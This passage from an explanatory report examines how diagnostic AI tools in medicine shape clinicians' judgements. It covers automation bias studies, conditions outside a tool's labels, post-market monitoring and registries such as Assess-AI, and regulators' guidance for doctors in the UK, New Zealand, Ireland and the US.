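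In both experiments, observers who had the marks looked at less of the image. In the first, the marks showed where a target might be. Observers with marks found more targets overall, but they missed more of the unmarked ones than observers without marks did. In the second, the marks gave information about what an item was, and misses did not clearly increase. Searching less of an image is therefore risky, but it does not always lead to more mistakes.

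Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, pasted cancers into real, normal breast X-rays and taught untrained participants to recognise the cancers. In one experiment, 24 people each searched 5,000 images, of which 100 showed a cancer. A red box simulated the software's output. It surrounded the cancer in 60 of the 100 images, appeared in the wrong place in 20 and was absent from the other 20.

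Participants missed about a quarter of the cancers that had no box, significantly more than another group missed in an experiment without any boxes. The aid therefore seems to have made people worse at finding the cancers it left out, even though the researchers had told them that a cancer could appear outside the box or without one.

A box in the wrong place can also affect how people judge what they find. In another experiment, participants looked for eight different masses, four cancerous and four benign. When they spotted a cancer outside the box, they correctly called it a cancer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when there was no box. A fracture tool can create a similar situation by correctly boxing a break while a tumour lies elsewhere in the bone, but the experiment does not show whether a correct box would have the same effect.

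Rarity makes such misses more likely, and many of the conditions outside a tool's scope are rare. Kunar and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory test in which people missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half the images, but up to 30 per cent of those that appeared in one image in a hundred. Clinical studies of this effect have had mixed results. One found that readers in a breast-screening service missed more cancers when cancers were rare, but another found that rarity made little difference to radiologists looking for several chest abnormalities.

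Untrained observers are useful because researchers can give them thousands of images with known answers, which few radiologists have time to read. Their results can show that the machine's marks change how people search, but can't be used to estimate how many tumours a radiologist would miss, because radiologists have years of practice, know what normal anatomy looks like and can consult the patient's history.

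Results from medical readers are mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study of bowel scans in which the software's marks drew readers' attention to polyps sooner. Readers also spent longer on each scan, which does not fit the idea that clinicians simply stop at the marks. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of doctors, Sánchez (2026) reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, but he classes this evidence as weak because it comes from small or non-randomised studies. The same review includes a large Swedish trial in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened, so an aid can miss some cancers and still help readers find more overall.

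### Findings that nobody was looking for

In all of these tests, people knew what they were looking for, but a clinician may not have considered a condition outside a tool's scope. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers on the subject. In the best-known study, radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules (small growths). The researchers had added to the last scan a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

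A later experiment by Williams and colleagues used real disease instead of a gorilla. Fifty radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two-thirds missed the mass and 30 per cent missed the nodes, and more experienced radiologists did no better.

None of these radiologists had software to help them, but some of the surgeons in the review did. In one experiment, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through the nose of a model head. Fifteen saw outlines of important nerves and arteries drawn over the picture. The researchers had added a loose screw and a misplaced optic nerve to the model, and the outlines showed neither. The group with outlines steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either problem.

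| Participants and task | Unexpected finding | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, lung nodules on CT | Gorilla | 4 of 24 |
| Radiologists, lung nodules on CT | Breast mass | 17 of 50 |
| Radiologists, lung nodules on CT | Swollen lymph nodes | 35 of 50 |
| Surgeons and trainees, no outlines | Screw or misplaced nerve | 12 of 17 |
| Surgeons and trainees, with outlines | Screw or misplaced nerve | 1 of 15 |
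| Students and junior doctors, no guidance | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 |
| Students and junior doctors, four kinds of guidance | Surgical clip | 2 to 4 of 10 in each group |

Of these tests, the comparison between surgeons with and without outlines comes closest to testing an out-of-scope condition, because the display helped with one task and showed nothing about the other problem. It is only a rough guide, because the groups were small and the outlines helped surgeons steer but did not provide a diagnosis.

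Extra work may also explain part of the effect. In another study, 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation. Only 3 of the 39 who counted instrument movements saw a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. Overlays made no substantial difference to what participants noticed. A busy emergency doctor may therefore overlook a second problem with or without software.

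Doctors sometimes catch abnormalities outside the question they were asked. In one study, radiologists read abdominal scans after being told that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the named organ more thoroughly but found about as many abnormalities in the other organ. Hults and colleagues note that radiologists normally check for incidental findings, so these readers may have been looking for them anyway.

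### Following a wrong answer

The standard demonstration with doctors is *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays by level of suspicion, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong.

The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

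These figures compare the radiologists' performance with good and bad advice, but not with no advice. Some of the images might have been difficult without any suggestion, so the AI may not have caused the whole fall. The first suggestions were also correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the later ones. Real products often gain trust in the same way, by being right about common conditions.

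Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which errors in a language model's written advice misled doctors who had been trained to use AI. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the trial in Pakistan, gave 44 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the doctors. These doctors averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

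Explanations can make an AI's wrong advice more persuasive to doctors. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) showed 220 doctors chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some doctors received a local explanation, which highlighted the part of the image behind the advice. Others received a global explanation, which compared the image with examples from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, doctors' accuracy was 93 per cent with local explanations and 85 per cent with global ones. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 24 per cent with local explanations and 26 per cent with global ones. Doctors also accepted advice more quickly with a local explanation, whether or not it was right.

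Highlighting the abnormal area of a scan can be particularly misleading when software labels a disease outside its list as one on the list. In a patient with scarred lungs, the highlight would correctly mark the scarring, and the doctor could confirm that the scarring is there but still accept the wrong name for it.

### Agarwal's experiment on AI advice and patient history

The largest of these experiments suggests that over-reliance is only part of the problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of patients from a Stanford hospital under four conditions (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023 working paper, revised November 2025).

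| | No patient history | Patient history |
|---|---|---|
| No AI scores | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| AI scores | X-ray and AI | X-ray, history and AI |

The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a research model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It received no history and gave a probability for each finding on its list. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would treat or follow up each finding.

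Most of the radiologists read each of 60 patients once, 15 under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would not remember the AI's scores. A third group of 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

The researchers set the right answers by averaging the opinions of five chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history. They measured each radiologist's error as the difference between the radiologist's stated probability and the right answer. If a finding was present and the radiologist gave it a 70 per cent probability, the error was 0.30. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

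The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its scores, their probability estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but their average error hardly changed. It was 0.226 with the X-ray alone. Seeing the AI's scores raised it by 0.003, which could be due to chance, and seeing the patient's history lowered it by 0.009, or 4 per cent.

The average combines opposite effects. AI scores helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologists had been unsure. But radiologists did worse with the scores when the AI was unsure, and when they had already been confident that a finding was absent. In these cases, the scores moved some of them away from a good judgement.

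A patient's history helps because different diseases can look the same on an X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch in the lung, which is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough and more likely to be cancer if not. The same applies to a broken forearm, where the account of the injury may matter more than the image. However, a history can only help if someone has taken it, and the notes in the experiment were sometimes no longer than the word "trauma".

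The benefit of history is also less certain than the main result suggests, because the specialists who set the right answers had seen the history, which favours radiologists who saw it too. The researchers repeated the analysis with other ways of setting the right answers. In the table, a negative number means a smaller error.

| How the researchers set the right answer | Effect of AI scores on error | Effect of history on error |
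|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority view (main result) | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Specialists' average probability | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Only cases where the specialists were clear | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Other participants, who had seen the history | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Other participants, who had seen only the X-ray | +0.019 | +0.003 |

Each estimate has a standard error of 0.003 or 0.004, so the smaller estimates could easily be due to chance. The benefit of history disappears when the people who set the right answers had not seen the history. That standard has the opposite weakness, because a diagnosis that depends on the history cannot be counted as correct. In most versions, AI scores did not clearly improve the radiologists' accuracy.

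### How radiologists weigh the AI's advice

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by Bayes' rule. They used odds, which are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Their model is roughly

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The weights b and d measure how much the radiologist relies on the AI and on their own reading, respectively. For an ideal radiologist, both weights are 1, and the AI's evidence counts only for what it adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87. The radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading, a pattern the researchers call automation neglect.

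The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's score as independent evidence. A radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray and often react to the same shadow, so the radiologists were partly counting the same evidence twice.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a finding, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's score, taken by itself, would multiply those odds by 4.

| What the AI's score adds | Ideal final estimate | Radiologist who gives the AI a quarter of full weight |
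|---|---|---|
| Entirely new evidence | 50% | 26% |
| Nothing new, because both saw the same shadow | 20% | 26% |

The radiologist in this example goes from 20 to 26 per cent whether or not the AI has found something new. That change is far too small if it has, and unjustified if it has not. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make radiologists worse than they were without it, because they would still move in the right direction, but counting evidence twice can. The model implied that this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in about a fifth of the assessments, and their errors did increase in those cases.

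The size of the underweighting depends on how the researchers interpret the radiologists' stated probabilities. After they corrected those probabilities for general over- or underconfidence, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.59 for the AI and 0.62 for the radiologist's own view. With or without this correction, they found that radiologists treated the two sources as independent.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists followed bad advice most of the time, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Dratsch's radiologists had to choose a category and could copy a suggested one, and the researchers had planted the errors. Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities from a real model, after studying 50 examples of its output. Neither experiment shows that doctors in general trust AI too much or too little. How much they trust it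 probably depends on how the software presents its answer and how often they have seen it fail.

Language models have produced a similar gap between what the software can do and what doctors gain from it. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases, doctors without it 74 per cent, and the model alone 92 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and seldom to both. When they weighted missed diagnoses heavily, their best arrangement sent about half the cases to a radiologist, mostly without AI. They calculated this for one finding at a time, using only the AI's score for that finding. Like the router that Sun and colleagues tested, such an arrangement could not send a patient to a radiologist because of an unlisted condition, so the calculation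 does not support removing the radiologist when the patient may have such a condition.

### Conditions the AI did not score

Agarwal's experiment comes close to testing unlisted conditions, because the radiologists' form covered far more conditions than the AI did. Judging by the number of observations, the form covered 102 conditions, and the AI scored 13 of them. Across all 102, AI scores changed the average error by −0.001, with a standard error of 0.001. The working paper gives no separate result for the 89 conditions that the AI did not score.

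The combined figure makes a very large increase in misses unlikely, but a smaller increase might barely change it. For example, if 1 patient in 100 has a condition, and the AI's scores lead radiologists to lower their estimate by 10 percentage points for each of those patients, the average error would rise by only 0.001.

The form may also have helped the radiologists avoid mistakes, because it took them through broad categories of disease one by one, including some that the AI did not score. A radiologist writing an ordinary report gets no such reminder. Before starting, the participants also had to answer a question about what a missing AI prediction meant, which many doctors who use commercial software will not have had to do.

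The radiologists also judged whether each patient was normal or abnormal overall, a question that indirectly covers unlisted conditions. Their error on this question rose by 0.013, from 0.419, when they saw the AI scores. The standard error was 0.007, so the increase may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the AI helped.

None of the experiments described here tested clinicians on a condition the diagnostic tool had no label for and reported the result separately. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give a fracture tool to half the emergency doctors in a study and show all of them the same X-rays, including some with bone tumours or infections. They could also include ordinary fractures with a history that does not fit the injury, and record how many doctors in each half would ask to see the patient alone.

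### Remedies that researchers have tested

A common suggestion is that clinicians read the image before they see the AI's output, so that they have to search all of it themselves. In laboratory experiments with edited mammograms, untrained observers missed fewer cancers when the computer's marks appeared after their first search rather than with the image.

The evidence from radiologists is less encouraging. The 35 radiologists in Agarwal's third group gave their own answers before seeing the AI's scores in a second reading. The scores did not improve their accuracy any more than that of the other groups. This comparison covered only the two main findings, both of which the AI scored, so answering first might still help with conditions the AI does not score.

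Software can also keep its marks hidden until the reader asks about a particular spot. In a 2013 experiment with mammograms, Hupse and colleagues found that readers detected more cancers with this kind of system than with ordinary marks. Readers have to search the image themselves because no marks draw their eye. But if a doctor clicks on a tumour and a fracture tool returns nothing, the doctor may be reassured. In the surgical clip experiment, also, only 4 of the 10 participants who could call up the guidance on demand noticed the clip.

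Warnings about a tool's limits have had mixed results. Researchers told some untrained participants that a wrong mark was likely to make them miss a cancer, and others that marks were very helpful. The wording made no difference. A stronger warning, with an instruction to ignore the marks, reduced both false alarms and the number of masses missed when the mark was in the wrong place. Participants still benefited from correct marks. But when only 10 per cent of the images contained a mass, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Hospitals particularly need warnings that work for rare conditions, and few would tell staff to ignore a tool they had bought. Even a notice that the software has abstained can backfire, as it did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

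General training in AI did not protect the doctors in Qazi's trial from planted errors. More specific training might work better, such as teaching radiologists when the AI is likely to be reacting to the same shadow they have seen. Agarwal and colleagues call for research on training but did not test any. Hults and colleagues warn that training people to notice rare events tends to help only with the task they practised. They suggest a second review by someone with a different goal, who might expect things the first reader did not.

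The largest improvement came from asking radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities. After their first experiment, Williams and colleagues gave this instruction to 30 other radiologists and showed them the scan with the breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only 3 per cent missed the mass, compared with 66 per cent in the first experiment, and 10 per cent missed the nodes, compared with 30 per cent. The equivalent for a doctor using a fracture tool would be to check the rest of the bone for disease and ask whether the injury fits the patient's account. The benefit could be smaller for doctors using AI, because Williams's radiologists had no AI marks to distract them.

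## What is known from routine use

Nobody has a reliable count of how often clinicians miss a condition outside their software's scope. Suppose a teenager comes to an emergency department with a sore knee. A fracture tool reports "NO FRACTURE", and the doctor agrees and sends him home. But the X-ray shows an early bone tumour, which a different hospital diagnoses four months later. The first doctor may never hear about it. The tool's log contains no error, because there was no fracture to find, and if the first hospital audits the tool by checking for missed fractures, this X-ray counts as a success.

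Partner violence is even harder to count, because there may be no later test that corrects the record. A woman whose doctor wrote "fall" may never return, or may return with another injury that she also blames on a fall.

According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), hospitals usually monitor AI through informal feedback from users, occasional audits and adverse-event reports. Feedback and reports depend on someone noticing a problem, and an audit finds only the kinds of error its designers chose to look for.

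### Fractures that radiologists or software missed

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared BoneView with radiologists' reports on 1,914 emergency patients at Semmelweis University in Budapest. In November 2023 the radiologists worked without the software, and the researchers ran it on the same X-rays afterwards. In February 2024 the radiologists could consult it if they wished. A specialist in bone and joint imaging determined the correct answers.

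| | November, no access | February, optional access |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 621 | 567 |
| Software's sensitivity | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| Fractures only the software found | 63 | 57 |
| Fractures only the radiologists found | 71 | 37 |
| Fractures both missed | 5 | 0 |
| All disagreements, including false alarms | 182 | 144 |

Subtracting the fractures that the radiologists found from those that the software missed gives the number that both missed. In November, for example, the software missed 76 fractures and the radiologists found 71 of them, so both missed five.

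Access to the software made little difference to the radiologists' sensitivity. In February they left out 57 fractures that it had marked. Nobody recorded when they opened its output, so they may have rejected those marks or never looked at them. The comparison between the two months is also unreliable, because the software's own sensitivity rose by almost six percentage points. Radiologists' access to its results cannot explain that rise, but the February fractures may have been easier for it to detect.

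One of the fractures that both missed was in a 41-year-old woman who had injured herself at home with glass and still had wrist pain the next day. A small piece of bone had broken off the triquetrum, one of the small wrist bones, and the break showed only on the side view. Both missed only five of the 1,188 fractures, but the true number may be higher, because an expert reviewed the disagreements to refine the right answers, and a fracture that both miss does not produce a disagreement.

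All 326 disagreements were about fractures, and the software had often mistaken a harmless extra bone for a broken one. The version in use could also mark other bone damage, and it correctly marked a "bone lesion" in a woman with a known chronic infection in her finger. But the researchers measured accuracy only for fractures, so the study gives no miss rate for infections or tumours.

It also left out much of the evidence that could point to abuse. The researchers excluded X-rays of the skull, face and neck, which BoneView cannot read, and X-rays of old, healed fractures. Facial and healed fractures can both be signs of partner violence. The specialist who set the correct answers had no clinical information either, so could not judge whether an injury fitted the patient's account.

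### Software that checks the radiologist

Software can also check radiologists' work for missed findings. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial system on 25,104 chest X-rays of adults that radiologists had already reported on at a general hospital in Tilburg and a cancer centre in Amsterdam. One program looked for abnormalities in the X-ray, another extracted the findings from the written report, and the system flagged the X-ray if the report seemed to omit an abnormality.

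The software flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1 per cent. A radiologist employed by its maker, Oxipit, dismissed all but 47, spending an average of about three seconds on each case. Radiologists at the two hospitals then confirmed 35 of the 47 as clinically relevant misses. Twenty-five were nodules or masses, six were collapsed lungs and four were areas of consolidation, where something other than air fills part of the lung. In one case, a radiologist had reported a normal X-ray for a 63-year-old patient with ovarian cancer. The software marked a spot in the right lung, where the cancer had spread.

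The system found real errors that people had made, but people had to pick them out from about 150 flags for each confirmed miss. The 35 confirmed misses are a minimum, because nobody reread the 19,815 X-rays that the system did not flag, and the maker's radiologist, who had no access to earlier scans, may have dismissed some real misses.

The system was also limited to a fixed list of seven kinds of finding, including nodules, rib fractures and misplaced tubes or other devices. An enlarged heart was not on the list, so the system would not have flagged one that the radiologist had overlooked. A second narrow tool can catch lapses on the conditions it covers, but like the first, it cannot flag conditions outside its list.

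### Doctors' accounts and complaints about them

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, commissioned interviews, held between August and October 2024, with 17 doctors who had used AI in the previous year. According to the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, many said that they felt confident overriding an AI system if necessary and that they remained responsible for the patient. Some did not trust the accuracy of diagnostic and decision-support software and spent extra time checking its results.

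In these interviews, a small group of doctors who already used AI described their own practice. Experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors often fail to notice when they should override a wrong answer. The interviews also dealt with cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, but a condition outside the tool's scope may not cause any disagreement. The doctor treating the teenager with the sore knee, for example, correctly agreed with the software that the boy had no fracture.

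The GMC's *Understanding doctors' experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK* reports that some doctors did not know whether the software they used counted as AI. This affects the other sources of evidence, because a doctor who is unsure whether the software is AI is unlikely to report a missed diagnosis as an AI problem.

Figures on complaints come from *First complaints made over clinician use of AI*, a July 2026 report in HSJ, a trade journal for the British health service. The GMC received eight complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025, each against a different doctor, and six more about five doctors in the first half of 2026. Of the eight, six ended at the first assessment and two went to investigation, with one still open. The regulator for nurses and midwives received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026.

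The GMC received 13,645 concerns about doctors in 2025 (Dean, 2026, *Concerns about doctors submitted to GMC jumped by 25% last year*), so about one in 1,700 was about AI. "Inappropriate use" could cover a letter drafted by a chatbot as well as a missed diagnosis, so these few complaints may not involve diagnostic tools at all.

Errors can be common even when few patients complain. Before a patient can complain about a missed diagnosis involving AI, they have to learn that it was missed, find out that software played a part, and decide that the doctor was to blame. Suppose, using invented percentages, that doctors using AI miss 1,000 diagnoses, 30 per cent of the patients find out, 10 per cent of those learn about the software, and 5 per cent of those complain to the regulator. The regulator would receive one or two complaints. A woman whose partner broke her arm may have no reason to think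 that anyone made a mistake about her X-ray if the doctor correctly diagnosed the fracture but missed the abuse.

### Adverse-event reports

In the United States, makers, importers and hospitals must report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, as well as malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports linked to AI devices from 2010 to 2023. They point out that many problems with AI involve no malfunction in the ordinary sense. A maker may therefore see nothing to report when its fracture tool clears a bone that has a tumour.

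The reports closest to an out-of-scope failure concern a laboratory machine made by bioMérieux. It identifies microbes grown from patients' samples by comparing each test result with a library of known profiles. The machine accounts for 319 of the 943 reports, and most of those 319 are about misidentified microbes. Babic and colleagues think many of these errors stem from limits in the library. If a microbe has no profile there, the machine can misidentify it as one that does.

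The reports are good evidence that this kind of error happens outside research studies, but weak evidence of its consequences, because Babic and colleagues could not tell how serious the errors were or whether the AI caused them. Laboratories can check a microbe's identity with another test, so a misidentified microbe is easier to discover than an overlooked tumour.

A missed diagnosis usually comes to light when the patient becomes ill, as in a case reported in January 2019. A patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a software-based heart test, and later developed severe chest pain. A new scan showed that the first result was wrong, and doctors referred the patient for an urgent heart procedure. HeartFlow investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software. Doctors had an obvious reason to look back at the earlier result because the patient had the disease that the test was meant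 to find. They would have less reason to look back at a fracture tool's output after diagnosing a tumour.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73 per cent did not state whether a health professional had made the report. MAUDE has no figures on how often hospitals use each device, so nobody can turn the number of reports into an error rate. A report also does not prove that the device was at fault. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* makes this point about a surgical navigation system whose owner denies that any credible evidence links its AI to patients' injuries.

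Recalls give a more direct test of whether a lack of reports means a device is safe. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in makers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing about 826 of them, yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, more than half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. They matched records by device and maker names, so they may have missed some reports, but a hospital relying on the same search would have had no warning about those 22 devices.

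Ren and colleagues also found that 12 of the 31 devices with reported "usage" problems had been recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. The "usage" category includes using a device in a way its maker did not expect, so it could contain cases outside the intended use. It also contains many other mistakes, and the codes do not separate them.

### What registries record

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a registry that lets hospitals compare their AI tools' results with those at other sites. The ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* list four kinds of data that hospitals submit: technical details of the scan, the AI result, patient demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. A language model checks whether each report mentions a specific finding, such as bleeding in the skull, as present. The registry then calculates how often the reports match the tool's results.

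A diagnostic tool can hide a condition that it has no label for. For example, a tool that detects only bleeding would not flag a small brain tumour in a patient who has no bleeding.

| Tool's result | Radiologist's report | Registry records | The tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleeding | Tumour, no bleeding | Agreement | Found |
| No bleeding | Normal scan | Agreement | Missed |
| Bleeding | Tumour, no bleeding | Disagreement | Found |
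| Bleeding | Bleeding | Agreement | Missed |

Both misses count as agreement, and the only disagreement comes from a case that the radiologist got right. Tracking disagreements is still useful because hospitals can trace them back to individual patients. The ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) explains that hospitals can do this on their own systems. If disagreements rise, staff may discover that the tool has started to label something else as one of the conditions on its list.

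The ACR could learn more from the data by asking the language model which serious findings in the report have no matching label in the tool. The answers would show how often radiologists catch such conditions, though not how often they miss them. The registry's coverage is also limited. The ACR's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026) lists 12 supported uses, including bleeding in the skull, collapsed lung and neck fractures, but not limb fractures. An early count by Radiology Business, in *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, found four health systems fully connected.

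Luis and colleagues tested a broader monitoring system in a simulation with two chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts. It checked for unusual images, changes in the tools' outputs and changes in how often human readers accepted those outputs. Most of the unusual images it found had quality problems that staff could correct. The output checks covered only the findings each tool could report.

Readers' agreement with the tools stayed level at one trust and rose over three months at the other. The researchers suggest the rise reflects growing automation bias, but readers may also have learned when the tools were right. Each trust had only four readers, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. Readers had to accept an output if they agreed with every finding the tool reported. A reader who noticed an unlisted disease could therefore accept the output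 without recording the disease, and the menu of reasons for rejection had no option for a disease the tool could not name.

To count missed diseases, a hospital would have to follow patients after the visit. It could identify everyone whose X-ray a fracture tool had cleared, search their records a year later for bone tumours and infections, and ask a radiologist to reread the original films. It would need the same figures from a period without the tool for comparison, because doctors also missed tumours then. For partner violence, it could review the earlier visits of patients who later disclosed abuse, but this would not count patients who never tell anyone.

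## What professional standards require of the clinician

If a tool has no label for a patient's condition, the clinician has to find it. Regulators in several countries hold doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. But neither the British nor the New Zealand guidance mentions conditions that a tool was not trained to recognise, so doctors have to use broader rules on competence, assessment, consent, records and incident reporting to work out their duty to catch these conditions.

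### The guidance and how binding it is

The General Medical Council (GMC) sets the standards for British doctors in *Good medical practice* and can act against those who do not meet them. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* explains how these standards apply to AI. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) goes into more detail and covers AI built into medical devices. Regulators generally use "must" for a requirement and "should" for a duty that may have exceptions.

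The Medical Council of Ireland published a position statement with five principles in October 2025. Cooney (2026) summarises it for the law firm William Fry in *Medical Council Publishes Statement On Use Of AI In Clinical Decision-Making*.

In the United States, 70 state boards license and discipline doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *FSMB Releases Recommendations on the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of AI* (2024) describes a report that delegates from these boards adopted. The report recommends compulsory continuing education on AI and covers accountability for its use. It advises the boards, so a doctor's obligations depend on the state.

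In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines on topics such as qualifications, oversight, disclosure and documentation. The workgroup will focus on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. That description fits a stand-alone retinal tool in primary care better than a fracture tool whose marks a doctor reviews.

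American radiologists also have detailed guidance in the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) and published in May 2026.

| Part of the duty | United Kingdom | New Zealand | Ireland | US radiology (ACR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the tool's use and limits | General duty to work within one's competence | Should | Should, through training | Should |
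| Notice patients outside its scope | No specific rule | Must be satisfied that the tool suits the patient | Should know when use is appropriate | Should know how age and other traits affect accuracy |
| Make one's own assessment | Doctor answers for the decision | Should check the output where practicable | Doctor's own judgement has final authority | User should be able to read the image unaided |
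| Tell the patient | Important to discuss use and limits | Must, if high-risk AI influences decisions | Should, in proportion | Encouraged |
| Record the reasons | No AI-specific rule | Should, in some cases | Should keep comprehensive records | Practice should consider it |
| Report incidents | Must | No AI-specific rule | Not among the five principles | Practice should review adverse events |

### Knowing the tool and noticing who falls outside its scope

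The Medical Council of New Zealand says doctors should know whether a tool involves AI, what it was designed to do, and its main capabilities and limitations, but does not expect them to be AI experts. For a fracture tool, this would reasonably include knowing the findings in its label set and the ages and body parts it covers. The Irish statement similarly asks doctors to learn how AI tools work and when to use them. The GMC expects doctors to recognise the limits of their competence and keep up to date, but has no specific rule about reading a tool's instructions.

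The Medical Council of New Zealand has a firmer rule about the individual patient. Before using AI, the doctor "must be satisfied that it is safe and suitable for the patient". A tool may suit nearly everyone in an emergency department and still be unsuitable for a six-month-old baby. The Council also says a tool's data need to be relevant to the doctor's patient group.

How well a doctor can follow this rule depends on why the patient is outside the tool's scope. The doctor can check the patient's age, the body part and the type of image against the instructions for use if the maker has stated the limits, but many makers have not. The doctor cannot check for an unlisted disease this way, because nobody yet knows that the patient has it. If a partner caused the injury, the tool may still be well suited to finding the patient's fracture. In the last two cases, the doctor can discover the problem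 only by assessing the patient more widely.

Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, propose that competence with clinical AI should include recognising out-of-distribution cases. They compare this to the skill needed to use ultrasound safely and expect hospitals to provide the training. Their article is a literature review, so the proposal is not binding. It is also demanding, because even software built to detect unfamiliar images often misses diseases that were absent from its training data.

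### Making a full assessment

All these bodies leave the final decision with the clinician. The Irish statement, as Cooney quotes it, tells doctors that their "final authority should be their own critical thinking, reasoning and judgement". Doctors in New Zealand should check that any AI output is accurate and appropriate for the patient, "as far as is reasonably practicable".

Checking an output is narrower than assessing a patient. The doctor who sent home the teenager with the sore knee and undetected bone tumour had checked the tool's "NO FRACTURE" result, which was accurate. A doctor applying New Zealand's second test, whether the output is appropriate for this patient, might ask what else could explain the pain, but the guidance does not make this explicit.

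The duty to look further comes mainly from the ordinary standards for examining and diagnosing patients. The GMC states that its professional standards continue to apply when doctors use AI. If a doctor would have taken a history, examined the knee and looked for bone disease before the hospital bought the software, they still have to do so. These standards are a sound basis for the duty, but they don't remind the doctor of it when the software is most likely to distract them.

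None of these bodies tells doctors to read the image before they see the AI's result. The experimental evidence for this is mixed, which may justify leaving the choice to doctors and hospitals. Asking radiologists to search for a broader range of abnormalities had a much larger effect in the experiment with the breast mass. A regulator could add such an instruction to its guidance in one sentence.

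### Telling the patient

The GMC considers it important for doctors to discuss the use of new technologies with patients, including other options, uncertainties and limitations. In Ireland, doctors should tell patients when AI is involved in their diagnosis or treatment and judge how much detail to give.

The Medical Council of New Zealand sets out three levels of requirements for telling patients about AI. For low-risk AI, a simple statement about how the doctor uses it and how the patient's data are protected is enough. If high-risk AI influences clinical decisions, the doctor must tell the patient explicitly. If AI plays a significant role in diagnosis or treatment, the doctor must also obtain the patient's informed consent, explain how refusing would affect their care, and record whether they consented. The Council does not define "high-risk" or "significant", so doctors have to decide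 whether using a fracture tool as a second reader requires consent.

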